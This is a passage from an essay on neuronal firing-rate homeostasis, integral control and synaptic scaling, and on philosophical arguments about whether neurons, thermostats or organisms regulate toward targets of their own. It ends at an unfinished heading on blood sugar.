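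The changes seemed to affect each synapse in proportion to its initial strength, so neuroscientists call the process synaptic scaling. If silence makes a synapse of strength 10 grow to 15, it makes one of strength 20 grow to 30. This lets a neuron change its overall sensitivity while keeping the relative strengths of its synapses, which are widely thought to store what the brain has learned.

A neuron can also change its intrinsic excitability, which is how readily it fires in response to the same input, for example by altering the number of sodium or potassium channels near the place where spikes begin. *Rem2 stabilizes intrinsic excitability and spontaneous firing in visual circuits* (2018) describes an experiment that used a virus to delete the gene Rem2 from scattered neurons in the visual cortex of young mice. In slices of the tissue, recorded eight or nine days after the virus was injected,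 the altered neurons fired spontaneously at 0.52 Hz on average, against 0.154 Hz for normal ones. Synaptic scaling had evidently not made up the difference. Rem2 may be part of the machinery that corrects the rate, or losing it may move the set point. A measurement at one time can't distinguish the two, and firing in a slice may differ from firing in a living brain.

### Rats with one eye closed

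In 2013 Keith Hengen, working with Turrigiano, reported the same kind of recovery in living animals. They recorded from the visual cortex of young rats that had lost the use of one eye. For two days firing rates fell in the half of the brain that the eye supplied. Over the next two days the rates rose until they matched those in the other half, although the eye was still closed. Brandeis University's *The brain's neural thermostat* compares the neurons to "a cold house heating up". The comparison is apt if the house's heating uses integral control, which, unlike simple proportional control, would predict this recovery while the disturbance continued.

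A group average can return to normal even if individual neurons don't, because some may end up firing too fast and others too slowly. Hengen and colleagues therefore followed single neurons in a second study, published in 2016. Each neuron returned to its own earlier firing rate. This recovery happened while the rats were awake and active, increased with longer periods of wakefulness, and stopped during sleep.

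Torrado Pacheco, Bottorff and Turrigiano (2019), in *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis*, tested for correction in the other direction by reopening the closed eye on the fifth day, when firing rates had already recovered. About a day later, the 35 neurons they followed were firing on average 114% above their rates just before the reopening. Two days after that, they were only 2% above. Firing rates in the other half of the brain hardly changed. The neurons' normal rates differed by factors of a hundred or more, and a statistical test indicated that the recovery of the average is best explained by each neuron returning close to its own starting rate.

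The return probably involved more than the extra activity wearing off. Torrado Pacheco and colleagues gave some rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning at synapses require. When they injected it as the eye opened, firing didn't rise. When they waited until the rise was under way, the rates still came back to normal. Synapses had also strengthened unevenly during the rise, but they weakened by a roughly constant factor during the return, as synaptic scaling would predict. The average miniature current fell by only 9%, from 11.56 to 10.51 picoamperes, while firing rates fell by half. So scaling may explain only part of the return, unless firing depends very steeply on input.

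Downward correction happened during sleep, whereas upward correction happened during wakefulness. Torrado Pacheco and colleagues compared two-and-a-half-hour periods when the rats were mostly asleep with equally long periods when they were mostly awake. Firing rates fell only in the periods of mostly sleep. Sleep didn't lower the rates of undisturbed neurons, so it seems to allow the correction rather than cause it. A programmable heating and cooling system could easily be set to cool only at night and heat only by day, though no household thermostat works this way.

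### A worked example

The recovery of a deprived neuron can be worked out with a very simple model. Let the firing rate r be the neuron's input I, also in hertz, multiplied by a gain g, which stands for the strength of its synapses:

r = gI

Let the target be 5 Hz, and let the gain change in proportion to the error:

dg/dt = (5 − r)/τ

This is integral control, because the gain at any time is its starting value plus the accumulated error divided by τ. The constant τ, here 2.5 Hz·days, determines how slowly the gain changes.

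At first the input is 5 Hz and the gain is 1, so the neuron fires at 5 Hz and the gain stays as it is. Then an eye closes and the input halves to 2.5 Hz. The rate drops at once to 2.5 Hz, and the gain starts to rise:

dg/dt = (5 − 2.5g)/2.5 = 2 − g

The solution, with t in days, is g = 2 − e^(−t), where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Multiplying by the new input gives the rate:

r = 5 − 2.5e^(−t)

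The error shrinks with a time constant of one day, so each day ends with about 37% of the error it began with. The firing rate is 4.08 Hz after one day, 4.66 Hz after two and 4.88 Hz after three. It approaches 5 Hz even though the input stays at half its old value, because the gain approaches 2.

If the gain depended only on the present error, the neuron would not recover fully. With g = 1 + (5 − r), the rate would settle at about 4.29 Hz. A leaky integrator also falls short, but by less. If its gain slips back toward 1 by a tenth of its excess each day, the rate settles at about 4.77 Hz, less than 5% below the target. The experiments can't rule out a shortfall this small, because Torrado Pacheco and colleagues' figure of 2% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The neurons may therefore be only approximate integral controllers.

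In the model, the gain is 1.98 by day four, so when the eye reopens and the input returns to 5 Hz, the rate jumps to 9.9 Hz, nearly double the target. This is close to the doubling in the rats, but partly for the wrong reason. The model's jump is instant, while in the rats the rise took hours and didn't happen at all in those that received the NMDA blocker at the time. The model's time constant is τ/I, so with the larger input its downward correction would have a time constant of only half a day. In the rats, correction took roughly two days in either direction.

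The same algebra describes a room with an integral controller. Let the room's temperature be the outside temperature plus u, the number of degrees the heater adds, and let u change by

du/dt = (20 − T)/τ

where T is now the room's temperature and τ is one hour. At first it is 10 degrees outside, u is 10 and the room is at 20. Then the outside temperature falls to 5. The room drops to 15 degrees and recovers as

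T = 20 − 5e^(−t)

with t in hours. After one hour it is at 18.2 degrees, and u ends up at 15. In both cases the error shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. If x is the error and c the time constant, the equation is dx/dt = −x/c, with c equal to one day for the neuron and one hour for the room. When the weather turns mild again, the room overshoots to almost 25 degrees, as the neuron overshot when the eye reopened. An on–off thermostat would simply leave the boiler off for longer.

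The heater adds to the outside temperature, whereas the neuron multiplies its input. But engineers build multiplying controllers too. Automatic gain control in a radio slowly lowers the amplification when the average signal gets stronger, so strong and weak stations sound about equally loud.

Both examples ignore the time a system takes to respond to a correction. A real room warms up gradually, and if the integral controller is too quick, the temperature is still rising when it reaches 20 degrees. For a room with a time constant of one hour, the controller's τ must be at least four hours to avoid overshooting. A neuron is in little danger of overshooting, since its firing rate responds within about ten milliseconds and the correction takes hours or days. The correction must also be slow so that the neuron can signal. Body temperature should hardly vary, but a neuron that held its rate at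 exactly 5 Hz from moment to moment could not signal anything. It can keep its average rate steady only over a period much longer than the signals it carries.

### Doubts about what the neuron holds steady

A thermostat's makers can say what it regulates, but neuroscientists have to infer what a neuron regulates by disturbing it and observing its response, and their findings differ. Lakhani, Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues (2024), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Spike Rate within Bursts in Two Distinct Preparations*, blocked GABA for 24 hours in nine cultures of mouse cortical neurons, much as Turrigiano and colleagues had done in 1998. The overall firing rate, averaged across the cultures, rose and was back at the level of untreated cultures a day later. But some individual cultures fired three or four times as much as before, while two nearly stopped firing and stayed that way.

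Neurons in culture tend to fire together in bursts, and the spike rate within bursts was the one feature that reliably returned to normal. It rose in every culture during the first half hour and returned to normal within hours. Lakhani and colleagues measured recovery as the share of the initial change that had gone after 24 hours, so a feature that rises to five times normal and falls back to twice normal has recovered by 75%. On average, the spike rate within bursts recovered by 90%, with little variation between cultures. Burst frequency recovered by 74% and burst duration by 47%, both with wide variation. The overall rate averaged minus 37%, which means it had typically moved further from normal.

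Lakhani and colleagues found something similar in spinal cords from chick embryos, where GABA excites neurons. Blocking GABA lowered the overall spike rate throughout the three-hour recording. In four of the five cords, the spike rate within bursts still rose and then came back down.

These results don't overturn those from the rats, where the researchers followed single neurons for days in a working brain. A recovery that takes two days would barely have begun in three hours. But the results show that an average can suggest homeostasis even when few of the individual cultures have it. Lakhani and colleagues also don't know how the cells sense the spike rate within bursts, and they suggest that the recovery may come partly from the neurons becoming so strongly excited that their sodium channels stop working. If so, part of the return to normal needs no sensor or error signal, which means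 that a quantity's recovery after a disturbance is good evidence of a control loop but not proof.

There is also some doubt about what the sensor detects. In earlier experiments from the laboratory where Lakhani's team worked, researchers blocked the main glutamate receptors in cultures, and the synapses scaled up by about the same amount however much the neurons were still firing. The researchers then added a feedback controller that recorded spikes and stimulated the neurons with light whenever the firing rate fell below a target, but the synapses still scaled up. In these cultures, at least, the loss of synaptic transmission seems to have triggered the upward scaling, not the loss of spikes. In the table's terms, the disturbance itself may drive the correction, as it does in heating systems that respond to an outdoor thermometer.

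After removing an eye from adult mice, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) found that only some of the excitatory neurons they followed regained their activity, and none of the inhibitory ones did (*Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*). The neurons that recovered were more likely to have been active together beforehand. Other researchers have proposed that the brain regulates the average rate of a whole population, the response to a stimulus, or the correlations between pairs of neurons. A criterion for mind that includes firing-rate homeostasis therefore has to allow for neurons in healthy brains that seem to lack it.

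A neuron may also regulate more than its average firing rate. Firing steadily at 5 Hz and alternating between 0 and 10 Hz give the same average, but the second pattern can carry far more information. In computer models, a neuron can control both its average rate and how much the rate varies by using one controller to adjust its firing threshold and another to adjust the strength of its synapses. If the rate were constant and the controllers had different targets, each would keep counteracting the other until one reached a physical limit. A related problem in engineering is windup, in which an integral term keeps growing after the actuator has reached its limit. The models avoid the conflict between controllers if the rate fluctuates much faster than the controllers act and at least one controller responds nonlinearly.

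### What the loop can settle

An ordinary thermostat does not add up its error over time, so a defender of a homeostatic criterion can correctly say that neurons regulate themselves in a way that the thermostat does not. If K means integral control, premise 2 of the objection is therefore false. But the objector can replace the thermostat with a temperature controller from a chemical plant or a car's cruise control. A cruise control typically contains an integral term, so it holds its set speed on a long hill. It is also a silicon system, and adding an integral term to a digital thermostat takes a line or two of code.

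Other parts of the body use integral control too. Parathyroid hormone and active vitamin D together act as an integral controller that keeps blood calcium near its normal level. Nobody has found a reason why adding up errors should produce experience in a cortical neuron and not in a gland. Neurons also make some corrections only in sleep or only in waking, and they have a second controller, but neither feature does much to distinguish them from a heating system, since engineers can add a timer and a second controller to one.

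The resemblance supports the objection less than it may seem to. The same equation fits a neuron and a heated room, but this doesn't show that they are alike in other respects, because the equation leaves out almost everything about them. It leaves out that the neuron's receptors are proteins the cell makes and replaces, and what happens to the cell if the correction fails. It also takes the 5 Hz target as given, though nobody chooses a neuron's target the way an engineer chooses one for a chemical tank.

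## Where the set point comes from

Many defenders of homeostatic criteria argue that the important difference between a neuron and a thermostat is that the neuron has a target of its own, while whoever turns the dial sets the thermostat's. If K requires a system to regulate itself toward a target of its own, the thermostat doesn't regulate in way K, and premise 2 of the objection is false.

### Serving a purpose and having one

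The idea goes back to Hans Jonas's 1953 critique of cybernetics. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called the target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful, and Jonas answered that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo is more complicated than a hammer, but both serve a purpose without having one. When a torpedo misses a ship, it fails to achieve the goal of the people who launched it.

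Jonas argued for this by imagining a torpedo with a human pilot, who watches the target and steers toward it. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is the pilot's instrument. Then an engineer replaces the pilot with sensors and a regulator that moves the rudder. Jonas denied that the regulator takes over the pilot's purpose along with the job, because it is one more mechanical part and resists its own decay no better than the casing does. He also denied that the purpose passes to the torpedo as a whole, which remains an instrument of whoever wants the target sunk.

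The replacement argument is not conclusive by itself, because a whole can have a purpose that none of its parts has. A cat has purposes even though none of its molecules does. Jonas needed a further reason to treat the cat and the torpedo differently, and he found it in an organism's need to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing.

Something can serve another's purpose and still have goals of its own. A guide dog serves its owner and also wants to eat. So the fact that a householder sets the dial for the household's comfort doesn't prove that the thermostat has no goals. The better argument that it has none is that, once we set aside the householder's goals, no others seem to remain.

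Jonas's distinction also casts doubt on whether a neuron has a target of its own, since a neuron is part of an animal and serves it much as a boiler serves a household. If neurons in the visual cortex fire at the wrong rates, the animal may see badly, and one could say that the neurons miss the animal's goal, just as the torpedo misses the navy's. Whether a neuron's target is "its own" therefore depends on whether the phrase means that nobody stored the target in the neuron, that the neuron can change the target, or that the neuron sets the target for its own sake.

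### A target that nobody stored

Early models of firing-rate homeostasis assumed a target without explaining where a cell would keep it. *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation* (O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, 2014) showed how a target could arise from ordinary cell chemistry. To make an ion channel, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and builds the channel protein from the copy. Both the RNA and the protein constantly break down, so the number of channels depends on how fast the cell makes and loses them.

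The model adds a regulator molecule, which controls how fast the cell makes the RNA. Calcium affects how fast the cell makes the regulator, which breaks down at a fixed rate. A simplified version puts the effect of calcium on the removal side. If m is the amount of the regulator and Ca the calcium concentration, then

dm/dt = a − b·Ca

Here a is the rate at which the cell makes the regulator, and b determines how strongly calcium speeds up its removal. The amount of regulator stops changing only when Ca = a/b. If a is 6 molecules a minute and b is 0.06 molecules a minute for each nanomolar of calcium, the resting point is 100 nanomolar. At 80 nanomolar the cell gains 1.2 regulator molecules a minute, so it makes more RNA and more channels, fires more and lets in more calcium. At 120 nanomolar it loses 1.2 a minute and these changes reverse. If a mutation halved b, the resting point would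 rise to 200 nanomolar.

As in any integral controller, m accumulates the error, but the number 100 is not stored anywhere in the cell. O'Leary and colleagues attribute the rates to structural properties of enzymes, such as how tightly they bind the molecules they act on. This would explain why cells of one type share a target.

The chemistry also limits how many targets a cell can have. If two regulators had different targets, no calcium level would meet both, and the result would be windup. In a simulation of such a cell, the numbers of both kinds of channel rose without limit. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that a single master regulator is preferable and may be necessary.

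A cell can reach its calcium target and still work badly. In the model, the relative speeds at which a cell makes its channels determine what type of neuron it becomes, and O'Leary and colleagues produced five types this way, including cells that fire steadily and cells that fire in bursts. Then they deleted one type of channel at a time. After losing one kind of calcium channel, a bursting cell fell silent, brought its average calcium back to the target, and ended up firing steadily instead of in bursts. A steadily firing cell that lost the same channel fired faster at first, and the correction then silenced it. Both cells ended at their target calcium level. So the set point of a neuron's loop isn't the same as the state in which the neuron works properly, and a defender who cares about what is good for a system can't simply infer it from the set point.

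Many machines regulate toward a target that they don't store. James Watt's steam-engine governor has two weights on a spinning spindle. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and close the steam valve, and as it slows, they drop and open the valve. The engine settles at the speed where the valve admits just enough steam for the load. No part of the governor represents that speed, but the builder can change it by altering the linkage.

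A more recent device works more like a nervous system. Feketa, Birkoben and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms*, built an analog circuit with two artificial neurons, one of which spikes faster as it warms and the other slower. Spikes from one neuron charge a capacitor, and spikes from the other discharge it. The capacitor's voltage drives an element that heats or cools a small plate holding the temperature sensors. The plate settles near the temperature at which the two neurons' spikes cancel out. When a lamp heated the surroundings to more than 40 degrees, the plate stayed below 30.

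Feketa and colleagues call this set point "system-inherent" because they could not work it out in advance. But they did influence it, first by adjusting one voltage until the plate settled near room temperature, and later by changing how strongly the artificial neurons inhibited each other, which lowered the set point from 29 to 27 degrees. So a circuit can have a target that is not stored in it, and that even its builders did not know in advance, although they chose the settings that produced it.

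Some unstored targets have no designer. After heavy rain a lake rises, its outlet carries more water, and the lake falls back toward its old level. That level depends on the inflow and the shape of the outlet, so it is a balance of rates, as in the neuron. Nobody thinks the lake has a mind. Having an unstored target therefore doesn't distinguish neurons from machines or lakes.

Much of human physiology may work without stored targets too. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) describes a dispute about body temperature. Hammel looked for the set point in the hypothalamus, but the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argues that the region Hammel had in mind doesn't compare the temperature with a reference. In his view, body temperature is a "balance point" among several partly independent loops, each with its own way of gaining or losing heat. Other physiologists keep the term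 "set point" as a metaphor for the value an animal defends. If Romanovsky is right, the household thermostat is unusual in having a target set on a dial.

### A target that the system changes

Bodies also change the values they defend. A person with an infection shivers and adds blankets in a room that would normally feel comfortable, until their body reaches a higher temperature. Hibernating mammals defend a much lower body temperature than usual and periodically warm up, which lets them get rid of waste. The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky called such changes rheostasis, after the rheostat, an electrical device with an adjustable setting. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word allostasis, "stability through change", for the way an organism adjusts its whole internal state to meet the demands it expects.

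It is less clear that neurons change their firing-rate targets. In the rats with a closed eye, single neurons returned to their own earlier rates, which suggests that their targets did not change. According to the review *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026), it is still unknown whether a target belongs to the single neuron or to the network, and whether targets change after injury or disease. The review adds that the recovery of firing rates doesn't show that the same set point controls how neurons grow and lose connections.

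Veneto, Kepçe and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning*, propose a model in which learning changes the set point. They base it on experiments in which mice learned to avoid a taste paired with something unpleasant. Four hours later the mice also avoided a new taste, but after a day they avoided only the original one. When the experimenters blocked synaptic scaling, the mice still avoided the new taste after a day, though not after two. Scaling therefore seems to help make the memory specific.

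In the model, a group of excitatory neurons fires at a rate r and has a set point θ. Its synapses weaken when r is above θ and strengthen when r is below it. The set point itself changes according to

τ dθ/dt = (r − θ) + (β − θ)

where τ is a time constant and β is a slower quantity that also drifts toward r. At any moment, θ heads for the point midway between r and β. When learning begins, β drops by an amount k. If r and β are both 1 and k is 0.25, β falls to 0.75, and θ starts to head for 0.875 as long as r stays at 1.

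The results depend heavily on k. With k at zero, the set points ended slightly higher than before, and the simulated memory never became specific. With k at 0.25, the set points fell, and the memory was specific by the end of the first day. With k at 0.5, the set points fell further and the memory became more specific. Veneto and colleagues describe k as a free parameter, and they introduced the sudden drop at the start of learning for convenience. They suggest that in an animal it might be tied to the reward or punishment.

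Apart from that drop, the set point mostly follows the neurons' activity. A thermostat whose dial slowly turned toward the room's current temperature could end up maintaining any temperature. So being able to revise a target isn't an improvement in itself, and a neuron that revised its target freely would regulate itself less than one with a fixed target. In the model, k provides a reason for the target to move in one direction.

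In computer simulations, whole agents can also change their own targets. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) compares two kinds of agent. One has fixed set points of 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for social contact. In the other, a stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol changes the set point for energy. That target depends on what has happened to the agent, though the programmer wrote the rule that connects the two.

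Many "adaptive" industrial controllers also retune their gains as a process changes, but most still work toward a known set point, as Dochain points out in a survey. An extremum-seeking controller has to find its own operating point. *Extremum seeking from 1922 to 2010* describes it as a system that finds the input at which some output is highest or lowest and keeps the process there. The idea dates from 1922, when the French engineer Leblanc was trying to supply electricity to a train car without contact.

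One common version of the method makes small test changes. Suppose the yield of a fermentation tank is 50 − (u − 6)², where u is the rate at which the tank receives sugar, and the controller isn't programmed with this formula. It starts at u = 4 and varies the rate slightly. The yield is 45.59 at 3.9 and 46.39 at 4.1, so the controller raises the rate until small changes in either direction no longer increase the yield, at u = 6. If the microbes change and the best rate becomes 8, the controller moves there, although no engineer specified either rate.

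But the engineer still chose the rule by which the controller picks a target, which is to maximise yield. Similarly, the target of the neuron in Veneto and colleagues' model changes according to a rule with the constants τ and k in it. A real neuron's rule would lie in its chemistry, and the neuron wouldn't have chosen it either. Any system that revises its targets by a rule, including a person, has some rule that it didn't choose. So the ability to revise a target can't be what makes a neuron different from a machine.

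### A target set by the system for its own sake

A stronger reading of "its own" concerns why a target matters. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, distinguish establishing norms from following them. A living system establishes norms because some conditions let it continue and others lead to its death, and it follows them when it acts to move toward the conditions that let it continue. A thermostat only follows a norm, by turning the boiler on at the right moments, and the householder establishes that norm.

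Barandiaran and Egbert simulate a metabolism attached to a mechanism that moves it toward higher concentrations of a chemical, as a bacterium swims toward food. Depending on the food around it, the metabolism can be in a viable region, where it keeps itself going, or in a precarious region, where it still exists but will die unless conditions change. They define the normative field as the change in conditions that would return the metabolism to the viable region. Its behaviour is norm-following if the effects of that behaviour correlate positively with this field.

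A toy version, simpler than theirs, shows how this works. Let A be the amount of some substance that the cell needs to make more of the same substance from food F, and let it also decay:

dA/dt = F·A² − A

With F = 1, the amount grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if A is below 1, though a real cell would also need something to limit the growth. A cell with A = 0.5 is dying, because it makes 0.25 units for every 0.5 it loses. It would recover if F rose above 2, so it needs its food to more than double. If it swims to where F is 3, it is following a norm. Nobody chose the threshold, which follows from the reaction that keeps the cell in existence. Unlike the level of the lake, the threshold marks whether the cell will survive.

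It is hard to dismiss a viability threshold as something every feedback loop has, since a household thermostat has none. It stays in equally good condition in a cold room and a warm one. But it isn't clear that a neuron's firing-rate target is tied to such a threshold either. A neuron that fires at 8 Hz instead of its target of 5 doesn't usually die of it, although extreme overactivity can kill neurons, so the target is not a boundary of the neuron's viability. In O'Leary and colleagues' model, a neuron even fell silent while keeping its target. The target seems to be useful mainly to the circuit and the animal.

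Designers of artificial networks have used a similar arrangement. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) describes networks that were losing their ability to learn new tasks as some units became active for almost no inputs and others for almost all. To correct this, the designers gave each unit a small controller. After each batch of data, the controller compares the unit's running average of activity with a target range, such as 49 to 51%, and adjusts the unit's threshold accordingly. The designers took the target from information theory. A unit that is either on or off can convey at most one bit per input, and only if it is on half the time. A unit that is on 10% of the time can convey at most 0.47 bits, and one that is on 1% of the time at most 0.08.

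So each unit has firing-rate homeostasis and a target that benefits its network. Nobody would say the target is the unit's own. If a brain's neurons also have targets because those targets suit the brain, then a neuron looks more like one of these units than like Barandiaran and Egbert's cell. The bacterium and the whole animal are better candidates for systems that set norms for their own sake.

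### Natural selection as the source of the target

A neuron's target depends on the rates of its enzymes. Those rates depend on the structure of the enzymes, which depends on genes that natural selection has shaped. The objector can therefore say that evolution set the neuron's target, as a person sets a thermostat's.

Stolting and Beer (2026) simulate this process in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* They modelled three groups of neurons that must fire in a fixed order to move food out of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Each neuron regulates only its own average activity, so it has no information about the order. Stolting and Beer used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing candidates, first to produce circuits with the right order and then to find regulators, including their activity targets, that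 could restore the order after a disturbance.

This worked for some circuits and not for others. The successful regulators had targets that the neurons could reach only when the circuit fired in the right order. Stolting and Beer conclude that real evolution has probably produced regulation that is only just good enough for the disturbances an animal is likely to meet. In an earlier model of the same circuit, O'Leary and colleagues had found suitable rates by hand-tuning and then a random search. With those rates, the rhythm returned in 93.5% of the networks after a disturbance that silenced the pacemaker cells.

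Philosophers have used selection to explain what it is for something to have a function. On Ruth Millikan's account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and this is why there are hearts today. A heart that can't pump still has that function, so the account explains how a part of the body can fail. By the same reasoning, the function of a neuron's loop is whatever earlier loops did that helped the animals that had them reproduce. The neuron's function comes from a process that has no purposes, unlike the thermostat's, which comes from somebody's purpose.

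But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always good for the organism. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the sting still has a function. So a function that comes from selection isn't necessarily a purpose that the organism has for its own sake. Selection also operates on machines. If a factory keeps producing one design of thermostat because earlier ones held the temperature, that design has a history of selection much like a heart's, and Stolting and Beer's targets arose by selection inside a computer.

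Fred Dretske looked for a source in the individual's own history. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished the event that triggers a behaviour from the cause that made the system respond to such events in that way. A fall in temperature triggers the furnace, but the furnace responds to it because an electrician wired the thermostat. In an animal that learns, experience can do the wiring, so that an internal state comes to control a movement because of what that state has indicated in the animal's past. Dretske thought evolution couldn't do this for an individual, because selection explains why animals with a certain wiring exist but not why a particular animal is wired that way.

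On this view, a neuron's firing-rate target is not its own if genes fix it, just as a thermostat's setting is not the thermostat's own, but it might be if learning changes it. Machines that learn from the results of their actions would also have targets of their own.

Accounts based on history also have an awkward consequence for experience. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of a living person, which he called Swampman. Swampman's neurons would have the same enzymes as the person's and would return to the same firing rates. But no selection or learning produced them, so their loops would at first have no function. Dretske later explained experience in terms of functions and accepted that such a copy would have no experiences. Many people find this hard to believe. If they are right, experience can't depend on the history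 of a set point.

### From set points to the whole organism

Bechtel and Bich complain that the cyberneticists narrowed the notion of homeostasis. This complaint also applies to the debate about set points, because set points had no role in Bernard and Cannon's wider notion. Bechtel and Bich note that Jonas had made a related complaint, that the cyberneticists ignored the larger system that a feedback mechanism belongs to and gets its goals from.

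Cannon's account of blood sugar shows the older way of thinking, in which no part of the body has to compare the level with a target. Sugar flows out of the blood when there is too much and back when there is too little. Cannon took 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre as the normal range. Above it, some of the sugar moves into loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. Above 180, sugar also starts to spill over into the kidneys. Below 70, the body turns glycogen back into sugar. Serious symptoms appear at around 45, so Cannon called the range from 45 to 70 the margin of safety.

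The wider notion also lets us judge a set point as right or wrong by whether it helps the organism to carry on. Raising body temperature by one or two degrees during an infection helps the organism to survive, according to Bechtel and Bich, but raising it by four or five does not. Both would count as successful regulation if all that mattered was reaching the set point.

A defender can therefore give up the claim about where the set point comes from. Machines can have set points that are not stored anywhere, and can revise them, so neither feature separates a neuron from a controller. Requiring a system to set its target for its own sake would exclude the household thermostat, the extremum-seeking controller and the units in a load-balanced network. But such a target seems to belong to the animal more than to any one of its neurons, and no property of the set point makes it the animal's own.

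An objector could reply that a data centre also maintains the conditions it needs for its activities, since it keeps its processors cool and its power steady. Bechtel and Bich answer that an organism both carries out its regulation and is what that regulation maintains. Its mechanisms are made by the network they belong to, whereas people build and repair a data centre's chillers. Whether a target is a system's own would then depend on what the system does to keep itself in existence, and on what it stands to lose if it stops doing so.

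## Having one's own existence at stake

Many defenders of homeostatic criteria think the most important difference between a thermostat and an organism is that an organism has to keep acting in order to exist, whereas a thermostat exists whether or not it regulates. A thermostat that regulates nothing all summer is unchanged in autumn. A bacterium that stopped regulating its chemistry would soon die, and by the end of the summer little of it would be left.

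If K means regulation that keeps the regulator in existence, the thermostat doesn't regulate in way K. Switching the example to a cruise control doesn't help the objector, because it too continues to exist when it isn't regulating anything.

### Jonas on need

Jonas worked out the idea in letters he wrote to his wife as a soldier in 1944. In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he compares a living thing with a particle of matter. The particle lasts without doing anything, a duration Jonas calls "mere continuance". A living thing keeps its form only by constantly replacing its matter. He later described this condition as "needful freedom". A dog is free of any particular batch of matter, since it is still the same dog after replacing most of its molecules. But it needs new molecules, which it has to get from outside itself.

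As Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas criticized cybernetics mainly for having no concept of need, concern or interest. A feedback loop can explain how an animal steers toward food, but not why food matters to it. On Jonas's account, food matters because the animal must replace the matter and energy it is always losing.

Jonas also thought that physical science could not discover this need. He imagined an observer who knew all of physics and nothing else. This observer would see particles streaming through a region of space and have no reason to count the organism there as one thing. In his view, we can recognise an organism because we are living bodies ourselves. Sachs disagrees, arguing that scientists can say what is special about organisms by describing how their parts maintain one another. Defenders of homeostatic criteria have good reason to prefer Sachs's view, because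 on Jonas's view our only evidence that a thermostat has no needs would be that we don't recognise ourselves in it, which is weak evidence.

### Making oneself

Maturana and Varela gave a causal description of this kind in the early 1970s. They used the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for a network of processes that makes its own components, including its boundary. In a cell, enzymes drive the reactions that produce the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep reacting. A thermostat is built in a factory and keeps a room warm, but none of its parts makes any other part.

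A cell has to keep remaking itself because its parts keep breaking down. Suppose it contains a million copies of a protein, half of which break down each day. To keep a million, it must make about 693,000 new copies a day. If it stops, it has 125,000 left after three days. Philosophers call a system precarious when its parts decay unless its own activity keeps renewing them. Healthy cells are precarious in this sense, but Barandiaran and Egbert's "precarious region" covers only cells that are already on the way to dying.

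In their early account of autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela called living systems purposeless and held that purposes exist only in an observer's description, as García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. Varela changed his mind late in life. In a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber, written under Jonas's influence, he argued that organisms have purposes of their own.

A laptop that cools itself is a harder case than a thermostat, because its fan protects it from damage. But the danger comes from the laptop's own operation, so switching it off removes the danger, whereas an active cell falls apart if it stops working.

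However, the claim that an organism must always act in order to exist isn't strictly true. When food runs out, certain bacteria form spores, tough capsules in which chemical activity almost stops, and they can revive years later. The claim does hold for active organisms, which are presumably the ones that matter here, since nobody proposes that a dormant spore has a mind.

### Di Paolo on better and worse

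A bacterium surrounded by sugar and one in a spot where it will starve in twenty minutes are both producing themselves now, so by the standard of autopoiesis they are doing equally well. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out this difficulty in "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005). Self-production alone gives an all-or-nothing norm, by which a system either keeps its organisation or loses it. It can't explain why one condition is better than another for a cell that survives in both.

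Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, which he defines as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When its states are close enough to the limit of its viability, an adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the limit from those that lead away, and acts on them differently. This weakens or reverses the dangerous tendencies, so the system stays within the limit.

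His example is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient, and some invented numbers show how the definition applies to it. Suppose the bacterium has 40 units of stored energy, spends 5 units a minute and dies when it has none left. Where it is now, it takes in only 3 units a minute, so it will starve in 20 minutes. If it swims toward the sugar and each minute of swimming raises its intake by 1 unit a minute, its store after t minutes is

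40 − 2t + t²/2

After one minute the store is falling by 1 unit a minute instead of 2, so the dangerous tendency has weakened. After two minutes the store reaches its lowest point, 38 units, and begins to rise. By the fourth minute it is back at 40. An intake of 4 is better for the cell than an intake of 3, though the cell is alive at both.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* compares the present concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and doesn't measure how close it is to death. If the concentration is rising, it keeps swimming, and if not, it soon tumbles and sets off in a random direction. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that this sensing doesn't depend on using the chemical as food, and that the bacteria swim toward some chemicals they can't use. So the bacterium follows a sign of food that can be misleading, and it is worse off when misled.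 A thermostat fooled by a child with a candle is no worse off, though the people in the cold room are.

The thermostat does part of what Di Paolo asks. It distinguishes a room that is too hot from one that is too cold and responds differently to each. But 19 and 21 degrees are the limits of people's comfort, and neither temperature endangers the thermostat. If an engineer adds a cut-out that shuts off the boiler when the thermostat's own plastic case reaches 60 degrees, the device detects a tendency that would destroy it and reverses it, so it seems to be adaptive.

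Di Paolo has an answer, because he requires adaptivity to rest on self-production. *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (Wheeler, 2011) explains the worry that, without this basis, an observer only attributes the significance to the system. The cut-out protects a casing that would have lasted just as well if the device had never regulated anything. A defender therefore needs both requirements, since a thermostat could meet the one about limits without producing itself.

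### How blood sugar maintains its own regulators

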